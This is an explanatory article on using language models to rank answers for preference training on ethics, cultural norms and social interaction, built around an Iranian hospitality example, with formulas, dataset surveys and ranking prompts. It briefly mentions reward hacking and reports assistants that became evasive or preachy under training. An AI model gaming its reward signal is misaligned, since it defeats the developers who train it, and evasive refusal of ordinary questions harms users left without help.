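# Using language models to rank answers on ethics, cultural norms and social interaction

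## Preference feedback and the shortage of human judgements on ethics and culture

Preference feedback trains a chat model on people's choices between answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training shifts the model towards answers like those marked as better. Since 2022 developers have increasingly used a second language model for the marking, because human marking is slow and expensive. This practice is hardest to assess on ethics, cultural norms and social interaction, where the better answer can depend on who reads it.

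The same two answers can rank differently in different countries. Suppose a dinner guest refuses a second helping, and the host asks a chat model what to do. One answer tells the host to accept the refusal and leave the dish within reach. The other tells the host to offer again warmly, and perhaps once more after that. In Iran the second answer is usually better, because of a code of ritual politeness called taarof. *We Politely Insist* (2025), a benchmark of taarof situations, draws on literature describing hosts who offer food several times and treat the first refusals as courtesy, and guests who say they aren't hungry even when they are. In a country where people mean a refusal literally, the first answer is better, because the second would lead the host to pester someone who has eaten enough.

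### From a comparison to a trained model

A preference pair is a question with two answers, one of them marked as better. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers on human feedback and found a common procedure for using such pairs. Developers start with a language model that can already write passable answers and sample several answers to each question, which crowdworkers then compare. Next, the developers train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number, to give higher numbers to the answers people preferred. Finally, they train the chat model itself, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

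A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the marks to the numbers. As Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, write it, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given question $x$, is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

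$r(x,y)$ is the answer's score, and $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every answer's score does not change the probabilities.

Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer in a pair and $y_l$ the other one, developers minimise

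$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

When 70 of 100 raters choose the insisting answer, its best-fitting lead in score is $\ln(70/30)$, about 0.85. The lead is the same whether all 100 raters were slightly unsure or the group consisted of 70 Iranians and 30 people who take refusals literally.

In the last step the policy $\pi$ changes so as to earn a high score without straying far from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

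$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term measures how much the policy's distribution of answers has moved, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, training tends to find odd text that the reward model happens to score highly, a failure known as reward hacking. Any new information about hospitality at this stage comes only through $r$, which contains only information from the raters' marks.

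### Why human judgements run short

Human raters were expensive long before chat models, and in the older papers surveyed by Kirk and colleagues, from 2014 to 2019, researchers were already looking for substitutes in the sentiment of a user's reply, the length of a response, and the similarity of an output to an existing human translation. When researchers moved to large language models, almost all of them hired crowdworkers, and most of those who aimed at "values" assumed everyone shares them.

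On that assumption, one rater per question is enough. The best-known public collection, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, contains 169,352 comparisons. According to Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 115 people produced them, all in English, with one annotator per prompt. Such a collection can be used to train a reward model, but not to find out whether a second person, or a person in another country, would have chosen the same answer.

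Three later datasets drew on much wider recruitment. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants talk with 21 language models and score the replies on a sliding scale. They asked each participant for two conversations about personal values, two about something controversial in their own community, and two about anything. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) showed social media comments to people in eight world regions and asked how offensive each comment was. For the third dataset, Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had annotators choose the best of four answers to each prompt. Some prompts were fixed, and the annotators wrote the others.

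| Dataset | People | Countries | Judgements | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 (by birth) | 68,371 scored answers | 1 |
| D3 | 4,309 | 21 | about 153,000 ratings of some 4,600 comments | about 30 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 (US, France, Italy, Brazil, India) | 233,319 comparisons | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The last column matters most for the dinner question. PRISM covers the most countries, but each participant rated only their own conversations, so two people seldom rated the same answer. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by grouping near-identical prompts. One group, on whether God exists, included seven religious and seven irreligious participants, and people in such groups still differed in which answers they liked. The participants all spoke English, and the sample leans White, Western and educated.

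D3 has many raters per comment, as a study of disagreement needs, but 30 raters spread over 21 countries means only one or two per country, and the design guarantees only three per region. The raters also judged single comments in English rather than comparing two pieces of advice. Community Alignment comes closest to the data needed to train a reward model. It contains comparisons between answers, two thirds of them in languages other than English, and enough people judged the same answers to show where they disagree. However, it covers only five countries, and Iran is not one of them.

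Larger collections of the right kind do not seem to exist elsewhere. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for safety datasets that record both the demographics and the country of their raters. They found eight among 1,062 candidate records, although in their analysis a rater's culture helps predict safety ratings even after accounting for age, gender and ethnicity.

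The arithmetic explains the gap. Take 5,000 everyday situations, covering meals, gifts, funerals, loans between cousins and the like. Ask about each in 20 cultures, with 10 raters per culture:

$$5{,}000 \times 20 \times 10 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

That is more than four times the size of Community Alignment, and it covers only one pair of answers per situation. At that dataset's median of 67 comparisons per annotator, collecting the judgements would take about 15,000 people, or some 750 in each culture. Ten raters is also a small sample. If a culture were split evenly on a question, ten people chosen at random from it would still divide seven to three, or more unevenly, about a third of the time.

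Money is only part of the difficulty. PRISM paid its participants £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or roughly £16,000 in total. Community Alignment paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. If each comparison took three minutes, a million judgements would take 50,000 hours and cost $1.4 million to $4.5 million at Community Alignment's rates. A large developer could afford that once. It would be harder to find 750 willing and attentive people in each of 20 cultures, and to find them again whenever the questions or answers change.

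The answers that raters compare can also lack variety. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss, where some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one. If the model supplies only secular replies, the raters cannot show that they would prefer a religious one, however many raters there are. The researchers tested 21 models on everyday prompts and sorted the replies along two dimensions from cross-national values research. Only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples contained at least one reply that leaned towards traditional values. When they asked a single model to write four answers that represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. In the dinner case, a reward model could not learn about insisting from a dataset whose answers all advise acceptance, even if every rater were Iranian.

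### A model in place of the rater

The substitute developers now use dates from December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), all then at Anthropic, wanted to train an assistant without any human labels for harm so that it would turn down harmful requests and explain why. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and trained the assistant in two stages.

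In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content. It then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a randomly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model produced two answers to each prompt. A separate language model received both answers, another randomly drawn principle and a multiple-choice question about which answer was better. The probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B" became the label. This process produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on the combined set, and then followed the usual RLHF steps. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the variant of RLHF in which a model supplies the preferences. A language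 model in that role is a ranker, though many papers call it a judge.

Crowdworkers then compared the resulting assistants in conversation. Bai and colleagues report the results as Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, rather than as win rates. At a given level of helpfulness, the assistant trained on AI feedback was rated more harmless than the ones trained on human feedback, and it almost never dodged a question. Part of that lead probably comes from a change of instructions. The crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer thoughtful answers over evasive ones when both were equally harmless. The workers who had labelled the older data used to train the human-feedback assistants had not been told this, and Bai and colleagues suspect that they rewarded evasion. Overtraining on the AI labels also made the assistant preachy, and it began telling people that they were "valid, valued,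 and cared for" whatever they had asked.

Under one of the 16 principles, the ranker picks the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Most readers will agree on how such a person would answer a request to break into a neighbour's wifi. But in the case of the host with the reluctant guest, people disagree about what is polite, so the ranker has to rely on a meaning learned in training. Bai and colleagues say in a footnote that they chose the principles ad hoc, and that a wider set of people should rework them and adapt them to the place where the model will be used.

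*Constitutional AI* changed several things at once, so it left open whether a model's labels are as good as people's when everything else is equal. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label answer pairs from existing datasets that people had already labelled. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the machine labels, used each to train a policy from the small model PaLM 2 XS, and asked people to compare each policy's answers with the starting model's.

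| Task | AI feedback | Human feedback | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over the starting model | 71% | 73% | – |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate over the starting model | 63% | 64% | – |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

Evaluators had no clear preference between the AI-feedback and human-feedback policies, choosing the AI-feedback policy 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which explained some of their gain over it. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, the win rates against the starting model fell to 59% and 61%, still level with each other. The harmlessness result is the most striking but perhaps the least informative, because a policy can raise its harmless rate by saying less, and the rate doesn't show whether an answer is careful or just empty.

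Lee and colleagues estimated that a machine label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. The machine figure assumes GPT-4's prices at the time and two passes over each pair, with the order of the answers swapped. The human figure is based on Google Cloud's annotation rate of about 11 cents per 50 words, scaled to the 304 words of an average example. It leaves out the cost of training annotators and hiring experts, and someone who knows how families in Shiraz behave at table is closer to an expert than to a general annotator. At these prices, the million judgements above would cost 60,000 dollars from a model and 670,000 from people, and token prices have dropped steeply since. Low prices also let developers relabel often, which is useful because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a reward model goes stale during training as the policy begins to write answers unlike those in the original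 pairs.

These results are good evidence for what Lee and colleagues tested, which was summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. They did not test contested moral questions or cultural fit, and two details suggest caution about extending the results that far. First, the ranker agreed with human labels on summaries 78% of the time, against 73 to 77% agreement among people, but Lee and colleagues measured the 78% only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident. That excluded close calls, and a question on which cultures divide will often look like a close call once raters from several countries are pooled. Second, a win rate treats the evaluators as one population with one preference, so a policy could tie with one trained on human feedback and still give the wrong advice to every host in Iran. Lee and colleagues also warn that a ranker's biases can pass into the policy and grow there,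 and they still regard carefully trained human experts as the gold standard for medicine, law and employment.

The method spread anyway. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats AI feedback as a standard tool, which developers first used for preference labels, then for evaluating models, and more recently for scoring answers against written rubrics in subjects where no program can check the answer. A statistical review with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the method as replacing $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ with $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. Xia and colleagues describe current training pipelines as increasingly replacing or supplementing human labels with a model's. They add that mixing a few human labels into a large volume of model labels does not generally remove the model's bias.

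### Three tasks inside one label

A mark on the dinner pair can depend on three different tasks, and a model may be good at one and poor at another, even though the symbol $P_{\text{human}}$ suggests a single quantity for a ranker to match.

*Stating a norm* means saying what people in some place expect. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a project on generating cultural norms for language models, sets this task alone, in a prompt almost identical to the dinner case. A host in Iran offers more food to a guest who is not very hungry, and the model must describe the convention an outsider would need to know, without judging the guest or deciding what the guest should do. A wrong description is a factual error. Iranians can say whether hosts repeat the offer, and a few informed people may settle the question for thousands of later judgements.

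*Applying a written norm* begins after someone has stated the norm. *NormAd* (2024) takes etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference work, and turns them into short situations in which a character either follows or breaks the norm. The situations leave out direct geographical references, so the model has to reason from the context it receives. The task resembles a judge applying a statute, and it can be difficult. For example, a norm of repeating offers to a guest doesn't cover what to do after the fourth refusal, or when the guest mentions a doctor's orders. People who accept the norm can still largely agree on whether someone has applied it sensibly. Zhang and colleagues used a ranker built on GPT-4o for a related task. They told it which value to look for and asked which of two answers expressed that value better. It matched their own labels 80 to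 91% of the time, depending on the language and the value.

*Deciding a contested question* is a different kind of task. From here on, "contested" means that informed people disagree about a question and share no procedure for settling who is right. Abortion and euthanasia are the usual examples, and PRISM invited participants to bring such subjects up. Etiquette can raise contested questions too. *We Politely Insist* collects descriptions of taarof, including one that says the custom can force people to do things they do not want to do, and another that says some speakers reject the ritual at the outset to take the pressure off. A host who knows the custom well and finds it coercive might ask whether to keep it up with an elderly aunt who would feel slighted without it. Everyone involved may agree on what the norm is and what it requires in this case, but still disagree about whether the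 host ought to follow it.

The million judgements would also be more useful for some of the three tasks than for others. For stating a norm, most would be redundant, since ten Iranians will mostly report the same custom. For applying a norm, they would help to find the awkward cases. For a contested question, they would show how opinion divides in each of the 20 cultures, but a developer would still have to choose what the model should tell the host.

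## Setting up the ranking task

A developer who wants a model to rank answers about hospitality needs a set of situations, a standard for comparing answers, and a format for the model's judgment. Any of these choices can determine the result before the model ranks anything. A collection of American advice columns is unlikely to include a host in Shiraz, Iran, and if the prompt requests only the "more helpful" answer, the model has to infer what "helpful" means in that setting.

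### Where the situations come from

Much of the public material on everyday morality originally comes from American websites. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gathered 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 62,000 were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly. Another 30,000 came from a corpus of short everyday stories and 12,000 from headlines of the advice column Dear Abby. Crowdworkers then wrote one to five rules of thumb for each situation, 292,000 in all. One rule is that running a blender at 5am is rude. Rules for the same situation can conflict. For someone who punches a friend for stealing, one rule is against injuring people and another is that wanting revenge is OK.

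All this came from 137 workers, of whom 89% were white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States, so Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking North America. Each rule also comes with a worker's guess at how many people would agree with it. The guess depends on who makes it, so it is an imperfect measure of controversy. When 50 people labelled each of the same 400 rules, women and city dwellers tended to expect more agreement than other workers did.

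*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collects actual votes from one of the same Reddit forums, with 626,714 verdicts from comments on 32,766 full posts. Commenters could blame the post's author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. Half the posts have eight or more votes, so a developer can often tell a lopsided case from a divided one, though the tallies don't record where the voters live.

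*Scruples* also contains 10,000 pairs of actions, with crowdworkers' votes on which action is less ethical. Lourie and colleagues matched the actions at random, so the pairs resemble preference pairs only in format. One pair compares asking a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in the library with putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. A ranker could learn from such pairs that some wrongs are graver than others, but it would learn little about choosing between two replies to the same host.

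Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) come closest to providing ready-made preference pairs in *Moral Stories*. They gave crowdworkers norms from Social Chemistry 101 and kept 12,000 of the resulting seven-sentence stories. Each story states a norm, a situation and a character's goal, followed by two actions and their consequences. Both actions achieve the goal, but only one respects the norm. A developer can turn the situation and goal into a question and the two actions into answers.

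However, Emelin and colleagues excluded controversial norms before the writing began, so the stories don't help with contested questions. The writers also tended to give good actions happy endings. A classifier that saw an action and its consequence, but not the norm or the situation, identified whether the action was moral with 98 to 99% accuracy. A ranker could do very well on these stories by spotting the happy ending, so a developer who uses them should probably remove the consequences.

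The main datasets on customs outside North America draw on either a reference work or local people. *NormAd* contains 2,633 situations that GPT-4-turbo wrote from Cultural Atlas entries. They are in English and reflect only the dominant custom of each country. For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had people describe customs they knew first-hand, and an AI helper turned each description into a multiple-choice question. Five people from the region then answered each question, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer. This left 1,696 of more than 3,000 questions, covering 45 countries and regions.

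That filter makes the answer key dependable when the task is to state a norm, but it also removes any custom on which five local people split three to two. Recruiting many more than five people would have been hard in some places. The recruitment platform had fewer than 30 active participants from Bangladesh, for example.

The World Values Survey has the widest reach but the least usable format. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports that its seventh wave covered 93,728 respondents in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page, the eighth wave began in January 2024 and should run until 2026, so studies that rely on the seventh use answers that are four to nine years old. Trained interviewers ask nationally representative samples the same questions, which crowdsourcing platforms can't match. But the survey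 has no user prompts or competing answers. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) notes that its 290 items use response scales, while preference training needs ranked answers.

Researchers therefore rewrite the items. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes turning a question about the importance of religion into a workplace policy decision with two options, partly because models often give neutral replies to survey questions. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) did this with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They dropped 18 of the 59 groups of questions because these covered beliefs about the world, such as whether elections are fair, or personal habits, such as attending religious services. The remaining 41 groups concern what people ought to do. Language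 models then used each respondent's answers to write scenarios, each with one reply that fitted those answers and one plausible reply that didn't. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs for 20 countries.

Rewriting the survey answers as synthetic pairs loses some information. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the original answers and 78% of the time using the synthetic pairs, where guessing would give 20%. Most of the national signal evidently survives. However, the models invented the scenes in the pairs, and a survey about values contains little information about everyday details such as second helpings.

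Of these collections, only the rewritten surveys contain two competing replies to a person asking for advice. A developer still has to sample the replies from a model, and they may all recommend the same thing.

### What makes an answer better

The least demanding standard is general quality, which works for any question and requires no preparation. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) used a widely copied prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth as factors for the ranker to consider.

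Its weakness is easiest to see if we separate choosing a criterion from applying it, as Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) do in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*. In mathematics the criterion is obvious and the hard part is checking the work. With advice, a ranker can apply a criterion perfectly and still misrank the answers because it picked an unsuitable one. If it rewards respect for the guest's stated wishes, for example, it will prefer the answer that tells the Iranian host to take the dish away.

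A prompt can name a moral theory as the criterion for ranking. Under utilitarianism, the ranker should prefer the advice with the best overall consequences, while under a theory based on duties it might consider what the host owes the guest. The ETHICS dataset, for instance, has separate parts for utilitarianism, deontology, justice, virtue and commonsense morality. Naming a theory makes verdicts easier to explain and criticise, but a utilitarian ranker that doesn't know about taarof will still conclude that the guest is full. And on contested questions, people often disagree about which theory to apply. Theories may be more useful as a diagnostic, since a question needs a closer look if its verdict changes with the theory.

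A written norm gives the model both the criterion to judge by and the relevant fact. Emelin and colleagues measured the benefit with a classifier that predicted whether an action was moral. On norms unlike those in its training data, its accuracy rose from 84% with the action alone to 92% with the norm added. In *NormAd*, the best models of early 2024 classified behaviour as acceptable, unacceptable or neither. They were right 51 to 56% of the time when given only the country. With the norm, GPT-4 reached 88% and the much smaller Mistral-7B reached 82%, compared with 96% for people. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because a version of it generated the situations. Current models have learned many more customs, so stating the norm probably helps less than it did for well-documented countries.

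A written norm can also mislead the ranker. Some situations in *NormAd* neither followed nor broke the norm supplied with them. People recognised 98% of these, while the strongest models recognised 42% on average. A ranker given a rule about repeating offers of food may apply it to a question about leaving early. The prompt should therefore let the ranker report that the norm doesn't apply.

A pairwise prompt for the dinner question, without a norm, could read as follows:

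> A user in Iran writes: "My dinner guest has refused a second helping. What should I do?"
>
> Answer 1: Offer again warmly, and perhaps once more after that.
>
> Answer 2: Accept the refusal and leave the dish within reach.
>
> Which answer gives the user better advice? Ignore the order of the answers and their length. Explain your choice in one or two sentences, then write "1", "2" or "tie" on the last line.

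With the norm added, it becomes:

> A user in Iran writes: "My dinner guest has refused a second helping. What should I do?"
>
> Norm: In Iran, guests often refuse food at first out of courtesy, and people expect a host to repeat the offer. If the guest gives a firm reason, such as a doctor's orders, the host should stop.
>
> Answer 1: Offer again warmly, and perhaps once more after that.
>
> Answer 2: Accept the refusal and leave the dish within reach.
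>
> Which answer fits the norm better? Ignore the answers' order and length. Explain your choice in one or two sentences, then write "1", "2" or "tie" on the last line. If the norm does not cover the situation, write "norm does not apply" instead.

The longer prompt gives the model a narrower question, because whoever wrote the norm has already stated the custom. Iranians can check the paragraph describing it without reading any of the model's verdicts. The prompt is also written on the assumption that the host should follow the custom, which a host who finds taarof coercive would dispute.

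A constitution replaces the single norm with a list of principles for every question. Anthropic's original method gave the ranker one randomly drawn principle per comparison. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a model the whole list and has it score its own answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any score is below 3, the model criticises and rewrites the answer, so a high score on one principle can't compensate for a breach of another. Suppose two answers score 5, 5, 2 and 4, 4, 4 on three principles. A developer who ranks answers by their averages would treat these two as equal, even though only the first needs rewriting.

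Bell and colleagues also report that models are better at detecting a breach in a finished answer than at avoiding one when writing. This favours rankers in general, because a ranker only has to detect breaches. The draft and its revision also form a ready-made training pair.

Large developers now publish long documents of this kind, among them OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Publication lets outsiders see what a company is aiming for and object to it, and some projects have invited the public to help with the drafting. One text can also cover situations that nobody foresaw, but its principles tend to be vague as a result. For example, one of the sample principles in *Reflect* calls for considering all perspectives in a balanced and inclusive way where cultures differ. But a host who is about to serve a guest may find a balanced survey of hospitality customs around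 the world the least useful of the available answers.

Rubrics are the most specific of these standards. A rubric is a checklist for one question, with points for each item. For the dinner question, it might award 3 points for telling the host to offer again, 2 for explaining that the refusal may be a courtesy, and 2 for saying when to stop. It might deduct 3 points for advice to keep pressing a guest who has mentioned a medical reason. If $c_k$ is 1 when an answer meets item $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the number of points, the score is

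$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

An answer that advises the host to insist and explains why, but omits when to stop, scores 5 out of 7, or 0.71. An answer that explains the courtesy but still recommends taking the refusal literally scores 2 out of 7, or 0.29. Developers can train the policy directly on this score, without preference pairs or a separate reward model.

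A rubric gives the ranker several small checks instead of one large judgement, and a person can see which check an answer failed. In Hong and colleagues' terms, the rubric's writer chooses the criteria and the ranker only applies them. But somebody has to write a rubric for every question, and if another language model does it, a machine is again choosing the criteria. The points can also hide a moral decision. Raising the penalty for pressure from 3 to 6 changes the balance between a host's duty and a guest's freedom, but it appears in the training data only as a number. A policy trained on the score may also learn to write replies that satisfy every item but that no host would want to read.

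The last of these standards is the expected view of a stated population. When Agarwal and colleagues had people in India, Brazil and Japan compare answers, they asked which response was more typical of values commonly held in the country. A developer can ask a ranker the same question. The ranker then predicts what people think instead of judging which advice is right, and the developer can check its answer against survey data. For a contested question this is considerably more honest, because the verdict is presented only as a report of opinion.

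However, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) finds that models reproduce some countries' values less faithfully than others', a pattern that appears in two international surveys. A country's typical view also leaves out its minority. PLURAL preserves some of that variety because each training pair starts from one respondent, and two respondents from the same country can produce opposite pairs. A ranker asked for "the Iranian view" has to give one answer for everybody, so a developer who trains on that answer has chosen to teach the majority's view.

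### Pairs, single scores and whole lists

The ranker can compare two answers, score each answer alone, or put a whole list in order. With $n$ answers there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and a careful developer runs each pair twice, reversing the order the second time.

| Format | Ranker calls for 4 answers | Ranker calls for 7 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, both orders | 12 | 42 |
| Pointwise | 4 | 7 |
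| Whole list | 1 | 1 |

Pairwise comparison takes a lot of computation, but it reveals small differences between answers. It can also produce circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Pointwise scoring avoids circles because it rates each answer separately, and the other answers can't influence the score. On a coarse scale, though, many answers get the same score.

*CulturalBench* shows how much seeing the alternatives can help a model. OpenAI's o1, the best model tested, answered 89.6% of ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly. Chiu and colleagues then had the models judge each of the four options separately as true or false, and counted a question as correct only if all four judgements were right. o1's score fell to 61.4%, while people's stayed at 92.4%. Part of the fall comes from the stricter scoring, under which blind guessing succeeds 6% of the time instead of 25%.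 But some of the success on the multiple-choice version was guesswork. Choosing the option whose wording was most closely associated with the country's name, without reading the question, scored 40% on that version. A pairwise ranker may be using the same shortcut when it picks an answer that mentions something associated with the country, such as saffron.

The models did worst on questions about customs with more than one right answer. In the true-or-false version, they averaged 21% on those questions and 50% on the rest. A pairwise prompt without a tie option would hide this weakness, because it forces the ranker to mark one answer as worse even when both are fine.

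Developers have to list a tie as an option in the prompt. In early trials with GPT-4o, Radharapu and colleagues found that the model usually picked a side unless the prompt included a neutral option, so they added one throughout. Even with that option, rankers often fail to declare a tie on contested questions. Hong and colleagues list other verdicts a developer could allow, such as "unclear" or degrees of preference, though their own rankers choose only between A and B.

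Written reasons help in training a ranker as well as in checking one. Annotators who compare answers often write a sentence or two explaining their choice, but the usual training method ignores these explanations and rewards the ranker only for a correct verdict. Hong and colleagues ran the same model with and without the annotator's explanation in its input, and trained the version without it to make word predictions closer to those of the version with it. On subjective categories, the resulting rankers beat those trained on verdicts alone by 2 to 9 percentage points.

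The explanations mattered most where the ranker chose its criteria. Words that named or defined a criterion made up 17% of the ranker's text but accounted for 44% of the measured difference between the two versions. These figures come from 102 of the ranker's texts, split equally between coding, science and general questions, so they are weak evidence about etiquette. Still, they suggest that when an Iranian annotator marks an answer as better, it may be worth also collecting the annotator's explanation, such as "he was only being polite."

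### Order and length

A model can rank an answer higher because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank seven answers to each of 2,714 prompts in 62 languages five times. The model wrote short reasons before each ranking and could mark answers as equal. With the model's randomness setting at zero, Devine changed only the order of the answers and the order in which the model discussed them between runs. Only 8.4% of the top answers came top in all five runs, while 20.2% of the bottom answers came last in all five.

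Devine attributes the instability to answers that were too alike to separate. A simple model shows how that can happen. Let $d$ be answer A's true lead over answer B, on the Bradley-Terry scale, and let $b$ be the bonus for appearing first. Then

$$P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A first}) = \sigma(d+b), \qquad P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A second}) = \sigma(d-b)$$

If A has a lead of 0.5 and the answer shown first gets a bonus of 1, A wins with probability 0.82 when it comes first and 0.38 when it comes second, so the more likely verdict depends on the order. With a lead of 3, A would be the favourite in both positions. The same bias therefore matters mainly when the answers are close.

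A developer can correct for this by running both orders and averaging the two arguments of $\sigma$, $d+b$ and $d-b$. The average is $d$, so the bonus cancels. This calculation requires the ranker's probabilities. Without them, the developer can keep only the pairs where the same answer wins in both orders, which discards most pairs whose true lead is smaller than the bonus.

Radharapu and colleagues used a less demanding remedy: they alternated the order across their questions so that each side came first half the time. This stops order from favouring one side overall, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts, each of which matters in training data.

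For longer lists, Devine measured consistency with Kendall's $W$, which compares the answers' total ranks over $m$ rankings of $n$ answers:

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here $S$ is the sum of squared differences between each answer's total rank and the average total. Identical rankings give $W = 1$. Suppose three runs rank four answers as ABCD, ACBD and ABCD. The totals for A, B, C and D are 3, 7, 8 and 12, so $S$ is 41 and $W$ is 0.91. If the runs give ABCD, BCDA and CDAB, the totals are 8, 7, 6 and 9, and $W$ falls to 0.11.

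Devine then trained one model on all the prompts and others on only the most consistently ranked ones. In five of six languages, the model trained on the most consistently ranked half did better than the one trained on all the prompts. GPT-4-Turbo graded that test, so the grading probably favored the same kinds of answers as the ranking did, and the questions covered writing, coding and general knowledge. Filtering for consistency removes close calls first. In ethics and culture, these include many cases that local knowledge would have decided, and this kind of test can't measure that loss.

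Reversing the order of the answers doesn't correct for length, because a ranker that favors longer answers will favor them in either position. The length adjustment in the Google experiment showed that people have a similar tendency. The simplest remedy is to make the answers similar in length before anyone compares them. Radharapu and colleagues capped them at 100 words, and Agarwal and colleagues set the same limit for the answers they showed to people.

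Very short answers also cause problems. When Radharapu and colleagues cut the answers to a bare "yes" or "no", GPT-4o gave them very low scores, apparently because there was so little to assess. "Offer again" may be all the host needs to hear, but a ranker that rewards depth will mark it down. An instruction to ignore length, like the one in the sample prompts, is easy to add, but a developer should test whether it works, for example by padding an answer with empty sentences and seeing whether its score goes up.

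### From scores to training pairs

Suppose a pointwise ranker has the norm about repeated offers and scores four answers to the host from 1 to 5:

- A, which recommends offering again once or twice and stopping if the guest gives a firm reason, scores 5.
- B, which recommends offering once more and then leaving the dish within reach, scores 4.
- C, which explains the custom and recommends insisting but doesn't say when to stop, scores 4.
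- D, which recommends accepting the first refusal, scores 2.

Four answers make six pairs. B and C have the same score, so that pair has no winner and the developer drops it. The other five go to the reward model, which at this point in its training gives a reward of 2 to A, 1 to B, 0.5 to C and 1 to D. For each pair, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference in reward into a probability $p$ that the preferred answer wins, and the loss is $-\ln p$.

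| Preferred answer | Other answer | Ranker's scores | Reward gap | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 5 and 4 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| A | C | 5 and 4 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| A | D | 5 and 2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| B | D | 4 and 2 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| C | D | 4 and 2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

The average loss is 0.50. The largest contribution comes from C and D, which the reward model ranks in the wrong order. Training changes each gap in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.62 for C and D but only 0.27 for A and B. After enough steps, D should fall below the other three.

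The ranker put A three points ahead of D and one point ahead of B, but the standard loss formula treats the two pairs the same because it uses only the order of the scores. Developers who trust the distances can require a larger reward gap where the scores are further apart, but that assumes the step from 2 to 3 means as much as the step from 4 to 5.

The dropped tie has a consequence too. Nothing in the five remaining pairs tells the reward model that B and C are equally good, so their rewards can drift apart for reasons unrelated to hospitality, such as length. A developer can keep the tie by counting it as half a win for each side:

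$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-g)$$

where $g$ is the reward gap between B and C. This loss is smallest when $g$ is zero, so training pulls the two rewards together.

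## Training on ranked answers to ethical dilemmas and cultural situations

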